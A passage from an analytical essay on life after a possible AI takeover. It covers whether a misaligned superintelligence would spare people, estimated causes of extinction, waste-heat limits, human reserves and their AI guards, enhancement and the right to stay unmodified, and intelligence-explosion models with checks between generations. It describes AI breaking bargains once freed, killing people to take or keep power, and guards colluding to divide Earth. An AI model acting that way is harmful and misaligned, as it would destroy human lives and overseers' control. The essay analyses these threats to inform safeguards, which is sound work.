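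The letter also suggests that the AI might be in a simulation designed to test it. Suppose it could gain one planet by killing everybody, but testers would give it ten for sparing people. If it cared only about the number of planets, sparing people would be the better choice whenever it put the chance of a test above 1 in 11. But this motive would weaken as the AI gathered evidence that its world was real, unless it had already bound itself to leave people alone.

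The Russian transhumanist Alexey Turchin has written a similar letter. In proto.life's *5 Ways to Save Humanity from a Malicious AI*, the physicist Stephen Holler objects that an AI that saw people as mere code would have no compelling reason to spare them. Turchin himself estimates only a 1 percent chance that a belligerent, very powerful AI would become friendly.

A direct bargain, in which people release a captive superintelligence in return for half the universe, looks even less promising. Soares points out in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* that, once free, the superintelligence would get twice as much by breaking the agreement. It would have a reason to keep its word only if people could examine its mind beforehand and tell whether it would. Anyone who understood a mind that well could probably build one that wanted to help people.

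Greenblatt has more hope of trade with others, such as alien civilisations that value human survival. This could include bargains between parties that never meet, where each acts on what it expects the other to do. But a trading partner might want something other than free people on a living planet. Other replies to his notes suggest that some would trade for humans in a well-kept zoo, or for a copy of humanity frozen at the moment of takeover.

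### Killing on purpose and by accident

An AI could kill people deliberately, and then it would matter much less how few resources a reserve required. Greenblatt separates the possible causes of human deaths, assuming in each case that misaligned AI has taken power.

| Cause of death | Deliberate? | Chance of extinction | Would very slight concern for people prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ruins the conditions people need | No | 15 percent | Often |
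| Killing people helps the AI take or keep power | Yes | 5 percent, if industry has not already caused extinction | Probably not |
| The AI wants people dead or changed beyond recognition | Yes | 4 percent | Probably not |

Overall, he estimates about a 25 percent chance of extinction, with half of all people dying on average. He calls the notes low-effort, and in the later discussion he raised the chance that industry kills most people from about 25 to 35 percent. Because the percentages are guesses, the last column is more useful. A reserve that requires few resources addresses deaths that occur as a side effect, but does much less about the other causes.

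Christiano thinks conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. In a race between AI systems, even a short delay to protect people could become a large disadvantage if growth is fast. An AI-run industry that waits a month ends up about 6 percent smaller than its rival if both double every year, but half the size if both double every month. A weak AI could also be more dangerous than a strong one in such a conflict, because killing people might be its only way to make sure they were harmless.

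Soares worries that people might build a rival AI, but a superintelligence could prevent this without killing them. A commenter on his post argues that assigning several superintelligent police to each person would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. The AI would then have no need to kill the residents of such a reserve as a threat, but they would live under constant surveillance.

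### How much heat Earth can take

Even a friendly civilisation could make Earth unlivable by running too much machinery on it, because nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, divide this by Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres and get 0.04 watts per square metre, which is negligible beside the 2.7 watts per square metre from the greenhouse gases people have added. A hundredfold increase in energy use would add about 4 watts per square metre, close to the warming effect of doubling carbon dioxide, even if all the energy came from carbon-free nuclear plants.

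Energy use has grown by about 2 percent a year since industrialisation, and at that rate a hundredfold increase would take more than 230 years. If it doubled every year, it would take 6.6. Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming with this formula:

Δ*T* = *T*₀ × [(1 + 4*Q* / (*S*(1 − *A*)))^(1/4) − 1]

*T*₀ is Earth's average temperature of 288 kelvin, *Q* is the waste heat per square metre, *S* is the strength of sunlight (1,360 watts per square metre) and *A* is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. The formula gives these results for the danger levels they discuss.

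| Warming | Likely effect | Waste heat per square metre | Energy use compared with today | Time to reach it if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2°C | Serious climate change once feedbacks add to it | 4 watts | 100 times | 6.6 years |
| 6°C | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity | 20 watts | 500 times | 9 years |
| 12°C | Large regions too hot for humans and most other mammals | 42 watts | 1,000 times | 10 years |
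| 42°C | Earth starts to lose its oceans | 172 watts | 4,300 times | 12 years |

The real warming would probably be greater, because the formula leaves out changes in the atmosphere such as extra water vapour. Even machines that released only a tenth as much heat for the same work would delay each date by little more than three years.

Solar panels on Earth mostly use energy that would have warmed the planet anyway, but they also absorb light that the ground or clouds would have reflected into space. Balbi and Lingam find that solar power produces, at best, about 30 percent as much heating as the same amount of nuclear or fossil energy. Switching to it would delay the same warming by less than two years.

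So after six or seven years of yearly doubling, heavy industry would have to stop growing or move off the planet. Factories on Earth would have to build the first ones in space, and this stage may be the most dangerous for people. Christiano considers a ruined climate a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. Governments could limit Earth's total energy use before rapid growth began. Ten times today's use, for example, would add only about 0.1°C of warming by the same formula. The limit would have to cover the whole planet even if the reserve were one continent, because air carries heat across borders.

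Industry in space would have far more room to grow, but it could still overheat Earth. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that life on Earth could survive a complete sphere of solar panels around the Sun only if the sphere lay outside Earth's orbit, and even then it would warm the planet. Because the collectors give off heat, leaving a gap for sunlight would not be enough to protect Earth. A partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun could supply 1.56 × 10^25 watts, nearly 800 billion times what the world uses, and warm Earth by less than 3°C. It would need 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, almost twice the mass of the Moon.

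The builders of a Dyson swarm would have some reason of their own to keep it cool, because solar cells work much less well when hot, as Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* explains. But collectors that ran well might still be warm enough to harm Earth, so people would need an explicit limit on heating as well as a right to sunlight.

### A promise of sanctuary

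*Sanctuary for Humans*, an online essay, proposes a commitment to shelter everyone now alive, indefinitely, by reserving Earth or the whole Solar System for humans. The commitment is meant mainly to help people think clearly. People who expect a new kind of mind to replace them will oppose it even if it would make the future better, which the essay compares to reasoning with a gun pointed at your head. A guaranteed home would remove the threat and would use one planet or star system out of perhaps a septillion (10^24).

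Earth would be much easier to reserve than the Solar System, because the Sun gives out about 2.2 billion times as much energy as Earth receives, and an expanding civilisation would have no other star for a long time. The promise of a reserve also assumes that people, or AI systems that obey them, still decide what happens to the rest of the universe.

The proposal covers people alive today but does not mention their children. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expects that under any vaguely democratic system most people would want to live on Earth in their physical bodies, and that many would want children. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, it would be about 20,000 times larger after a thousand years. A permanent reserve would therefore need either a rule about family size, which would limit people's say over their own lives, or a way for some people to leave.

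### Zones without advanced AI

A government could create a smaller reserve by keeping advanced AI out of an island or region. Employers and officials there would still need people, so residents would keep some of the influence that people elsewhere might gradually lose. But the ban would not stop a virus, an army or warmer air from outside.

Medicine would be a constant difficulty. If outside AI designed a cure for a common cancer, residents could accept the drug and depend on a system they had rejected, or refuse it and let people die. Accepting it seems the better choice, provided the zone could make the drug itself. The zone would also need something to sell in return, and the wage ceiling suggests that outsiders would pay little for most of its work.

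### Islands, bunkers and settlements in space

A refuge protects people by separating them from a disaster, so its usefulness depends on how the disaster spreads and how long it lasts.

| Refuge | Pandemic | Nuclear war | Collapse of trade and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote island | Good, if it closes its borders before anyone infected arrives | Fair, though smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests | Fair, if it can grow food and repair its own equipment |
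| Underground shelter | Good until supplies run out | Good against blast and fallout | Poor, because residents eventually need the surface |
| Settlement off Earth | Good, if nobody brings the disease | Good, unless someone attacks it | Very poor until it can make its own spare parts |

Refuges could be valuable if an AI tried to take over and failed. Greenblatt expects that failed attempts could kill many people, for instance through an engineered virus, and a population on an isolated island might survive and could later rebuild. Islands are probably the best choice for now because people already live on them and know how to feed themselves there.

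None of these refuges could hide people from a hostile superintelligence. A secret shelter would have to be built and supplied without leaving any records, and its residents, lights and machines would give off heat. A settlement in space would be even easier to see, because anything warm enough to live in glows in infrared against a cold background.

The superintelligence could also search for decades, while the residents would eventually need to farm, mine or repair something in the open. It could also harm them without finding them, by overheating the planet, which would ruin the island's harvest and leave people in the bunker with no habitable surface to return to.

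### Who guards the border

Someone must grant a reserve while people still have influence, because an AI that had already taken over would have little reason to negotiate. The promise must also limit heat and pollution from outside, hold through every later generation of AI and, above all, have someone to enforce it.

North Sentinel Island, in the Indian Ocean, shows what setting aside territory involves. Its people reject contact with outsiders, but they could not keep out a modern navy. They can live as they do largely because India, a much stronger power, has chosen to leave them alone and forbids others to approach.

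Human governments could guard a reserve only while they were stronger than whoever wanted to enter. After that, an AI would have to guard it, and its makers would face the problem of giving it the right aims. It would need to keep other AI systems out and probably stop residents from building a dangerous one inside. It would also have to let residents leave if they wished, so that they were not imprisoned there.

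People might be safer with several guards from different makers, since each could report the others for breaking the agreement. But the guards could agree to divide Earth among themselves, and the residents would have no way to stop them.

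## The case for changing humans, and the case for a right to stay unmodified

The residents of a reserve would depend on guards far more capable than themselves. Some people would rather end that dependence by making humans more capable too, and they think survival in current form is the wrong aim. *A Path to Human Autonomy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, opens with the biologist Michael Levin's remark that "Persistence in current form is impossible", because every species either dies out or changes into another. The essay argues that people must "grow to keep up" with AI, because otherwise they will either become its powerless wards or have to force technology to stand still.

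Levin is right about species, but evolution usually takes hundreds of thousands of years to replace one, so the remark doesn't show that anyone alive today has to change. The better arguments concern what people would lose by staying as they are.

### What people might gain by changing

The wish to remake oneself is much older than computers. Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces it to a 1486 work by Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, in which God tells man to be the "free and proud shaper" of his own being. On this view, people who improve their minds are doing something very human.

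Chalmers preferred integration because he thought isolation and inferiority were worse. Isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere. Living beside AI as its inferiors could make human lives much less significant, and it might not work because the machines would run enormously faster. He would rather be a peer of AI systems than their inferior, even if they valued human happiness above everything else. He also thought minds based on human ones would share our basic values, which developers have to instil in any other kind of AI.

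Vinge called the human route "intelligence amplification". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he argued that it is probably much easier than building AI from nothing, because humans already embody solutions to the hardest development problems. He counted ordinary tools as a start, and suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments. Organisers later allowed this, and for some years the best teams beat computers playing alone. Then the programs improved until a human partner added almost nothing. A merger of human and machine could go the same way, with the biological half of the mind slowing down the rest.

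The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and people to merge with it by 2045. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he called people who decline to merge "mostly original substrate humans", or MOSHs (the substrate is the material a mind runs on). In the book's version of 2099, "grandfather legislation" protects their rights, but people without implants can't converse meaningfully with people who have them. They would therefore have little say in anything beyond their own affairs.

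Kurzweil's dates depend on biology moving at the speed of computing. The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, a review of his 2024 book, objects that "There's no Moore's Law for tomatoes". However good a drug looks in a simulation, researchers still have to test it on living bodies, and the same applies to brain implants.

Very long lives give another reason to change. Vinge thought that a mind which stayed at the same capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. To live indefinitely it would have to grow, but he wondered what fellow feeling the grown mind could have with the one it started as. That doubt is also a reason not to change, because someone who changes enough may not survive in any sense they would care about.

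The same doubt applies to giving up the biological brain, which Chalmers expected integration to require eventually. Suppose surgeons replaced 1 percent of a woman's brain each month with circuits that did exactly the same job. If she survives each operation, she survives all hundred and ends up as a computer. But if a scanner copies her brain and leaves it intact, she is still in the scanner, and the copy seems more like a new person. Theories of personal identity are disputed, so anyone who uploads risks dying.

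### Smarter humans to make AI safe

Enhancement might also protect the people who decline it. Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* describes the mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who spent seven years at MIRI and concluded that neither he nor, probably, anyone else was clever enough to make AI safe. He hopes that parents will be able to have much more intelligent children, some of whom will solve the problem. He also hopes the technology will become cheap enough for everyone.

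*A Path to Human Autonomy* proposes "digital people", conscious software with human values, as a defense against rogue AI. They could copy themselves, run fast and keep improving, so a rogue AI would have to catch up with them. Their makers would need to hold back other AI until the digital people were ready. The essay also warns that, under enough pressure, digital people might "optimize away their humanity" and become as dangerous as the systems they were meant to fight.

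Intelligence alone doesn't make anyone safe. Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be less dangerous than building AI, but one of his reviewers pointed out that it would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder, since evolution has made humans competitive. A brilliant child might also grow up to build more powerful AI rather than safer AI, as many brilliant people already have.

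### Machines as heirs

Some people would accept a future without humans, provided that machines carried on. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the computer-controlled robots of the day to simple invertebrates and wrote that a thousandfold increase in computing power would bring them to the level of reptiles. *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, a paper from 1995, continues the sequence to robots that reason like humans within about half a century. Humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, "depending on your point of view", and Moravec saw little difference between the two.

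Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a different argument for a similar view in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no single body decides what humanity does, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession, by AI or by augmented humans, is inevitable. He added that people can choose to see the machines as their offspring and take pride in them.

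Even if Sutton's prediction is right, that doesn't make the result good. Someone could welcome machine descendants and still insist that they leave living people alone, just as parents can be proud of children who surpass them but object to being killed by them. If the AI systems that replaced humans were not conscious, nobody would be left to enjoy their achievements. Nobody has given AI researchers the authority to decide for eight billion people whether machines should replace them.

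Supporters of succession sometimes call the preference for humans a prejudice, like racism. In *Humanity's End*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar replies that racism harms people who exist, whereas deciding not to create posthumans harms nobody, because there are none yet (Bronstein, *Book review*, 2010). This answer works well now, but it would stop working once somebody built a conscious machine.

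### What brain implants can do

In *The Merge*, Vance recounts how Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink. In January 2024, a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of his brain that controls movement. When he thinks about moving a cursor, the electrodes pick up the brain activity and software moves the cursor on the screen.

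Few people have such devices. About 120 patients in China had kept a brain implant for more than a month, according to 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026), published in November. 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) compares this with 21 trial participants at Neuralink in January 2026 and 10 patients at its rival Synchron in November 2025, but cautions that the Chinese total combines several teams.

China approved the first invasive implant for sale in March, as Chu reported in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*. Neuracle's device lets some people with spinal injuries grasp objects by controlling an air-powered glove. China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported the first commercial operation in July. By November, doctors had written 12 prescriptions.

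Speech through brain implants is improving fast. One participant in a Neuralink trial reached 75 words a minute in the first week of use, with about one word in 17 wrong, according to IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026). That is about half the speed of ordinary English conversation, but a large gain for someone who cannot speak. The result comes from one person, and Neuralink didn't explain what the participant was asked to say or whether the performance lasted.

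Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, the rate at which a person's choices convey information. The figures below for mouse users and Neuralink participants come from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The figure of 200 comes from Paradromics' *Clinical Study*, the company's benchmark of its own implant. The other two are Vinge's estimates from 1993.

| Connection | Bits per second |
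|---|---|
| Able-bodied person using a mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Fastest Neuralink participants | More than 10 |
| Rate that Vinge thought would greatly help stroke patients | 100 |
| Paradromics' benchmark | More than 200 |
| Possible link through the optic nerve, according to Vinge | About 1,000,000 |

Jin (2026), in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей*, reports that Neuralink has since trained AI on 50,000 hours of brain signals and that its users can move a cursor faster than healthy people. This is the closest thing to enhancement so far. But these devices send intentions out of the brain, and a faster cursor doesn't help anyone understand a proof or detect deception by an AI system. All the trials on Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page are for people with severe impairments. For a healthy person, the implant would replace a mouse but require brain surgery.

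A link that improved thought itself would be much harder to build. Vinge doubted that pushing a dense grid of electrodes into an adult brain would work, but suggested that the grid might work if it were present while the brain was forming in the embryo. He proposed trying this on animals. If he was right, the most powerful implants would be available only to people who received them as embryos, and so could not have agreed to them.

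### Embryo selection, embryo editing and the length of a childhood

Some fertility patients can already choose between embryos using polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genes. American companies sell these scores for disease risk, and some also offer predictions of intelligence. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that picking the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add only about 2.5 IQ points on average.

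Better scores would help, but there are diminishing returns to choosing from more embryos. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and differences between siblings' scores are smaller than those between strangers by a factor of about √2. If a score explained 10 percent of the variation in IQ, the expected gain would be roughly:

gain = *k* × √0.10 × 15 / √2 ≈ 3.4 × *k*

Here *k* is how far the best of a group lies above its average, in standard deviations. It is 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred, so the gain rises from about 5 points to about 8. Neither gain would let an ordinary family's child outthink a superintelligence.

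Editing embryos could in principle do more than selecting among them, because it isn't limited to the variants the parents have. But thousands of variants affect intelligence, each very slightly, and editing can damage DNA it was not meant to change. By late 2025 several American start-ups had announced plans to study embryo editing, mostly to prevent disease, but no country had approved using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

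Even a perfect method would be slow. AI might speed up the laboratory work, but children would still take as long to grow up. An embryo chosen in December 2026 would be born around September 2027. In March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, the child would be about six months old. The child would reach 25, a normal age to begin serious research, in 2052.

Uploading might come sooner. *A Path to Human Autonomy* predicts the first complete scan of a human brain, down to the connections between cells, by the mid-2030s, with a working copy perhaps a couple of years later. Even that is late compared with the companies' plans. Benson-Tilsen's proposal therefore makes most sense alongside a halt of 25 years or more, and people who oppose a long halt can't rely on it.

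### The threat to those who decline

Agar separates moderate enhancement, which keeps people within the range of the best humans, from radical enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. His examples of radical enhancement in *Truly Human Enhancement* include running a marathon in fifteen minutes, living for a thousand years and thinking a thousand times faster. He accepts some moderate enhancement but argues that people should reject the radical kind.

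Part of the argument is about what people would lose. Agar thinks human relationships, art and morality are valuable from a human point of view, and sees no evidence that posthumans would still value them. Bostrom expects that posthumans would still enjoy chess and quantum physics. Bronstein sides with Agar, noting that few humans take much joy in picking lice out of one another's hair, as chimpanzees do.

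The remaining arguments concern safety. If posthumans were as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees, they might treat humans as humans treat chimpanzees. A posthuman with a thousand years to live would have more to lose from an untested medicine than a human with fifty, and so a reason to test it on unmodified people first. Poor people would face this danger without having chosen to stay unmodified, because many still can't get treatment for malaria, let alone an enhancement.

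Agar's argument is incomplete because AI may create most of these dangers even without human enhancement. Unmodified people would be just as far below a superintelligent machine as below enhanced humans. Enhanced people might speak up for their unmodified relatives, depending on whether they felt closer to them or to the machines. Vinge hoped for "benign treatment" of people who remained unaltered, and even imagined giving them the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves, though that appearance would not give them a say in how they lived.

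### A treaty for the endangered human

In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) propose banning some changes outright. They argue that human rights rest on membership of one species, so a new species would threaten the foundation of those rights. In their draft treaty, they warn that creating one "could easily lead to genocide or slavery". They believe that no scientist or company has the authority to redesign humanity, and that only a body representing everyone on Earth should decide whether to do so.

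The draft Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species would require countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with deliberately altered embryos, eggs or sperm. Countries would also have to regulate fertility clinics and accept the treaty as a whole. Annas and colleagues wanted to make starting such a pregnancy an international crime. The ban would shift the burden of proof to supporters of a technique, who would have to get the law changed before using it.

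The draft covers only reproduction. Adults could still get brain implants or upload their minds, and parents could still choose among unaltered embryos. In 2002 cloning looked like the most urgent threat, but machines and implants have since advanced faster.

Governments could not agree even on a treaty against human cloning. France and Germany had proposed one, but in November 2003 a United Nations committee voted 80 to 79 to suspend discussion for two years, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *2003 CGS Report on the UN Cloning Treaty Negotiations* (2003). Much of the dispute was over whether to also ban cloning embryos for medical research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead.

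### When a free choice becomes compulsory

Even if nobody ever forces adults to accept implants, competition could have much the same effect. Suppose 100 equally good lawyers apply for 10 posts, so each has a 10 percent chance. If 10 of them get a brain implant that makes them better at the job, the other 90 have almost no chance. Once all 100 have the implant, clients may get better advice, but each lawyer has had brain surgery and is back to a 10 percent chance. Any lawyer who refused the implant would be shut out of the profession.

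Surveys suggest that most people would see being modified as a pressure rather than an opportunity. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 American adults, 20 percent said they would want a brain chip that let them process information much faster and more accurately, and 78 percent said they would not. Opinion was almost evenly split on editing a baby's genes to reduce the risk of serious disease, but nearly three quarters expected most parents to feel pressure to do it if it became widespread.

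People's answers also depend on what they think others will do. In a 2023 *Science* study by Michelle Meyer and colleagues, 38 percent of Americans said they would probably screen embryos to slightly improve a child's chance of attending a top college, if they were already using IVF and the screening was free and safe. People were more willing when told that most others in their position did it. These answers are about hypothetical products, and a person who refuses in a survey might decide differently after losing a job.

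Competition between countries could be harder to escape. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes two hypothetical nations run by AI, where humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, and eventually takes over the first. A country that protected its unmodified citizens generously might be at the same disadvantage. But the article points out that new ways of living don't always destroy the old ones. Bacteria, for example, survived the arrival of animals.

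### What the law protects already

Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty, allows changes to a person's genes only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to alter the genes of descendants. *Heritable human genome editing* places this rule within a traditional view that human rights law protects the integrity of the human genome. The treaty binds only about 30 countries, not including Britain, Germany, China or the United States. It doesn't stop parents from selecting embryos for intelligence, because selection changes no genes, and it has no rule about brain implants.

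In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 96 countries had policies on editing human embryos, and that 75 of them prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, Congress instead forbids the drug regulator to consider applications for trials, and must renew this rule in its spending laws.

These protections did not stop the biophysicist He Jiankui, who used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. Chinese guidelines already forbade this but set no clear criminal penalty. The authorities learned of the births from a journalist's report and videos that He posted. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The punishment could not undo the edits,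 which the children will carry all their lives and may pass on.

Newer laws protect the mind mostly by protecting brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it, and two years later its Supreme Court ordered the company Emotiv to delete brain data a headset had recorded from a former senator. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights already contains a broader right to physical and mental integrity. These rules would help someone whose employer wanted to read their brain signals, but not someone who couldn't get hired without an implant.

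Wisconsin has come closer to a right to refuse. A 2006 state law prohibits requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted, though an employer may still prefer people who volunteer.

### What a right to stay unmodified would have to include

A ban on forced modification would let the lawyers in the example refuse the implant, but they would still be unable to earn a living. A useful right would therefore have to include an income that didn't depend on accepting changes, especially if AI had already pushed wages down. Laws against discrimination could help for a while by making employers prove that a job needs an implant, as many countries already make them justify rules that exclude disabled people. But employers could easily prove this if the implant made people much better at the work.

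Unmodified people would need access to services as much as money. If banks, courts and hospitals dealt with people only through implants, an unmodified person could be rich and still unable to see a doctor. Norway faced a small version of this problem with digital payments, and since 2024 its law has required most shops to accept cash. A similar rule could require essential services to offer ordinary speech and writing at a speed unmodified people can follow. Someone would also have to keep testing medicines on unmodified bodies after most patients had changed theirs.

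Political standing is the hardest part. In a country of 10 million voters, one uploaded citizen who made 10 million copies would control half the votes. Counting the copies as one person would prevent this, but it might be unjust if each was conscious and had begun a separate life. Unmodified people could instead have reserved seats or a veto over laws about their bodies, but either protection would last only as long as the majority respected it. The sociologist James Hughes hopes that humans, posthumans and chimpanzees will share rights as persons. Agar replies that chimpanzees have no such standing today, and it is unclear what would change the minds of those with the power to grant it.

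The right to stay unmodified would also have to cover children, but parents' choice is limited with or without a ban on heritable editing. A ban keeps the next generation unmodified by taking the choice away from parents. Without a ban, parents who want their children to stay unmodified may feel pressure to modify them anyway. A child who grows up unmodified can still choose an implant later if one works in adults, but a child with edited genes can't undo the edits. That is a reason to wait when waiting does little harm, though a much weaker one for a fatal childhood disease.

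### What each side assumes

The case for changing humans assumes that enhancement will arrive before superintelligence, or that somebody will hold AI back until it does. On present plans, AI is well ahead. The case also assumes that a greatly altered person is still the same person, keeps enough of their old values to be safe, and adds something that a machine alone could not. People who would accept machine heirs don't need these assumptions, but they have to believe that the heirs' lives would be worth having and that people alive today have no right to object.

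The case for a right to stay unmodified depends on more capable beings, whether enhanced humans or AI, continuing to honour it when they no longer need to. Lawmakers would have to distinguish treatment from enhancement clearly enough to write rules, even though a device that restores a paralysed person's control of a cursor may soon move it faster than a healthy hand can. Countries would have to ensure that protecting people who refuse modification does not put a country at a competitive disadvantage. Enough people would also have to want to stay unmodified after their friends, colleagues and rivals have changed.

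## How much time would separate the thresholds?

Enhancing people would take decades, since a child chosen as an embryo today would not turn 25 until 2052. The other safeguards are quicker. Inspectors need months to register the world's large chip clusters, and engineers may need years to build secure tracking into new chips. People without savings need years to acquire a share of the AI economy before wages fall. All these plans assume that some time will pass between the thresholds. If AI took over its own research in March and far exceeded every human by June, people would have only the safeguards they had already set up.

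Which strategy looks sensible therefore depends largely on the expected gap. People who expect weeks between the research thresholds have good reason to want a halt before the first one, while those who expect decades can leave most of the work to courts, regulators and voters. Checks at each threshold suit the cases in between, where people have time to study one model before the next arrives. Even if the research thresholds came close together, the physical ones might come years later, because power stations and chip plants take time to build.

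### When progress feeds on itself

Many models of an intelligence explosion adapt one that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, roughly how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it improves. *L* is research labour and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 74 percent, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of *A* halves the percentage improvement that the same researchers can make in a year.

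While people do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation changes this, because better software also enlarges the workforce. If a new version needs half the compute, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Labour then rises in proportion to *A*. If the supply of chips stays fixed, the growth rate becomes:

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

where *c* is another constant. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate falls as the software improves, and progress fades. If they are equal, progress stays exponential. If λ is larger, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

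The table shows how this could change the gap between two thresholds that would be ten years apart at today's pace. The first doubling of software quality is assumed to take 4.5 months, the recent rate that Chan and colleagues use.

| λ | β | λ/β | 1 + λ − β | Each doubling takes | Time for ten years' worth of today's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15 percent longer | About 100 years |
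| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | As long as the last | 10 years |
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 18 percent less time | About 25 months |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 24 percent less time | About 19 months |

The table has separate third and fourth columns because two papers define *r* differently. Chan and colleagues define it as λ/β and call it the returns to research effort. The philosopher Toby Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). Both equal 1 exactly when λ equals β, so they give the same answer on whether progress speeds up, but they can differ on how much. For example, the last two rows have the same *r* by Chan and colleagues' definition, but the gap between thresholds is six months longer in one of them.

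The model describes growth in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence, and Ord calls the result a labour explosion. A million competent researchers might never have an idea that one brilliant researcher would have. Progress could therefore be faster than the model implies if the AI researchers also became more intelligent.

### Why progress would probably not become infinite

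In the table's bottom row, the equation reaches infinite progress after 19 months, which nobody expects to happen. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave a simple example of the same pattern in 1985, with the numbers Chalmers later used for his speed explosion. In Solomonoff's example, AI makes computer chips faster and runs on those chips, so each doubling of speed halves the time needed for the next, from two years to one year to six months and so on.

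After *n* doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2^*n*) years have passed, which is always less than four. By the tenth doubling, the researchers are working at 1,024 times their original speed, and the four-year limit is less than a day and a half away. To stay on schedule, they would have to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips in 17 hours.

Ord's theorem, from August 2026, turns this practical difficulty into a general condition. Ord defines the generation time as the time AI takes to go once round the loop of building better AI. If *T*ₙ is the *n*th generation time and Δ*A*ₙ is the improvement it brings, progress becomes infinite at a finite date only if both of these hold:

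*T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite

Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is unlimited

Even huge improvements in each generation cannot produce a singularity in the mathematical sense if generation times shrink too slowly. If the times shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If they shrink slightly faster, as 1/*n*^1.01, the total is finite, and even small, diminishing improvements are enough to produce one.

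Progress therefore cannot become infinite if there is a minimum generation time. If no generation of chips in Solomonoff's example can take less than three months, speed still rises 16-fold in the first three years and nine months, but then doubles every three months. That is a 16-fold increase every year, which is still exponential growth. Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a different model, in which each improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI workforce and progress never becomes infinite, however short that delay is.

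Ord thinks a lower limit of this kind is very likely. Replacing today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but it would probably soon run out of useful changes. Ord therefore thinks growth in an explosion would more likely outpace any exponential for a while than become infinite. Progress would speed up as AI replaced human labour, settle at a fast exponential rate, then level off near some physical or technical limit.

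A steady tenfold speed-up would not be a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it could still be a safety problem because it would fit ten years of progress into each year.

### Checks tied to each generation

The theorem helps with one kind of safeguard. If every new model needs a training run of about three months, a government that checks each model before the next run has about four chances a year to refuse that run. Unlike in Solomonoff's example, those chances would not shrink to nothing. A compulsory waiting period between generations could guarantee those chances even if training became much faster.

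But models could improve by larger and larger amounts between checks. At ten times today's pace, a model could pass one check comfortably and its successor could be far beyond human control three months later. A waiting period would work better with a limit on how much capability may rise in one generation.

Official checks would also have to cover more than the main training run. Developers can improve an existing model through further training or better tools, and these shorter cycles might run many times between checks. Inspectors would have to decide when a modified model had changed enough to count as a new one, and developers would have good reason to dispute those decisions.

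### Estimates of the returns

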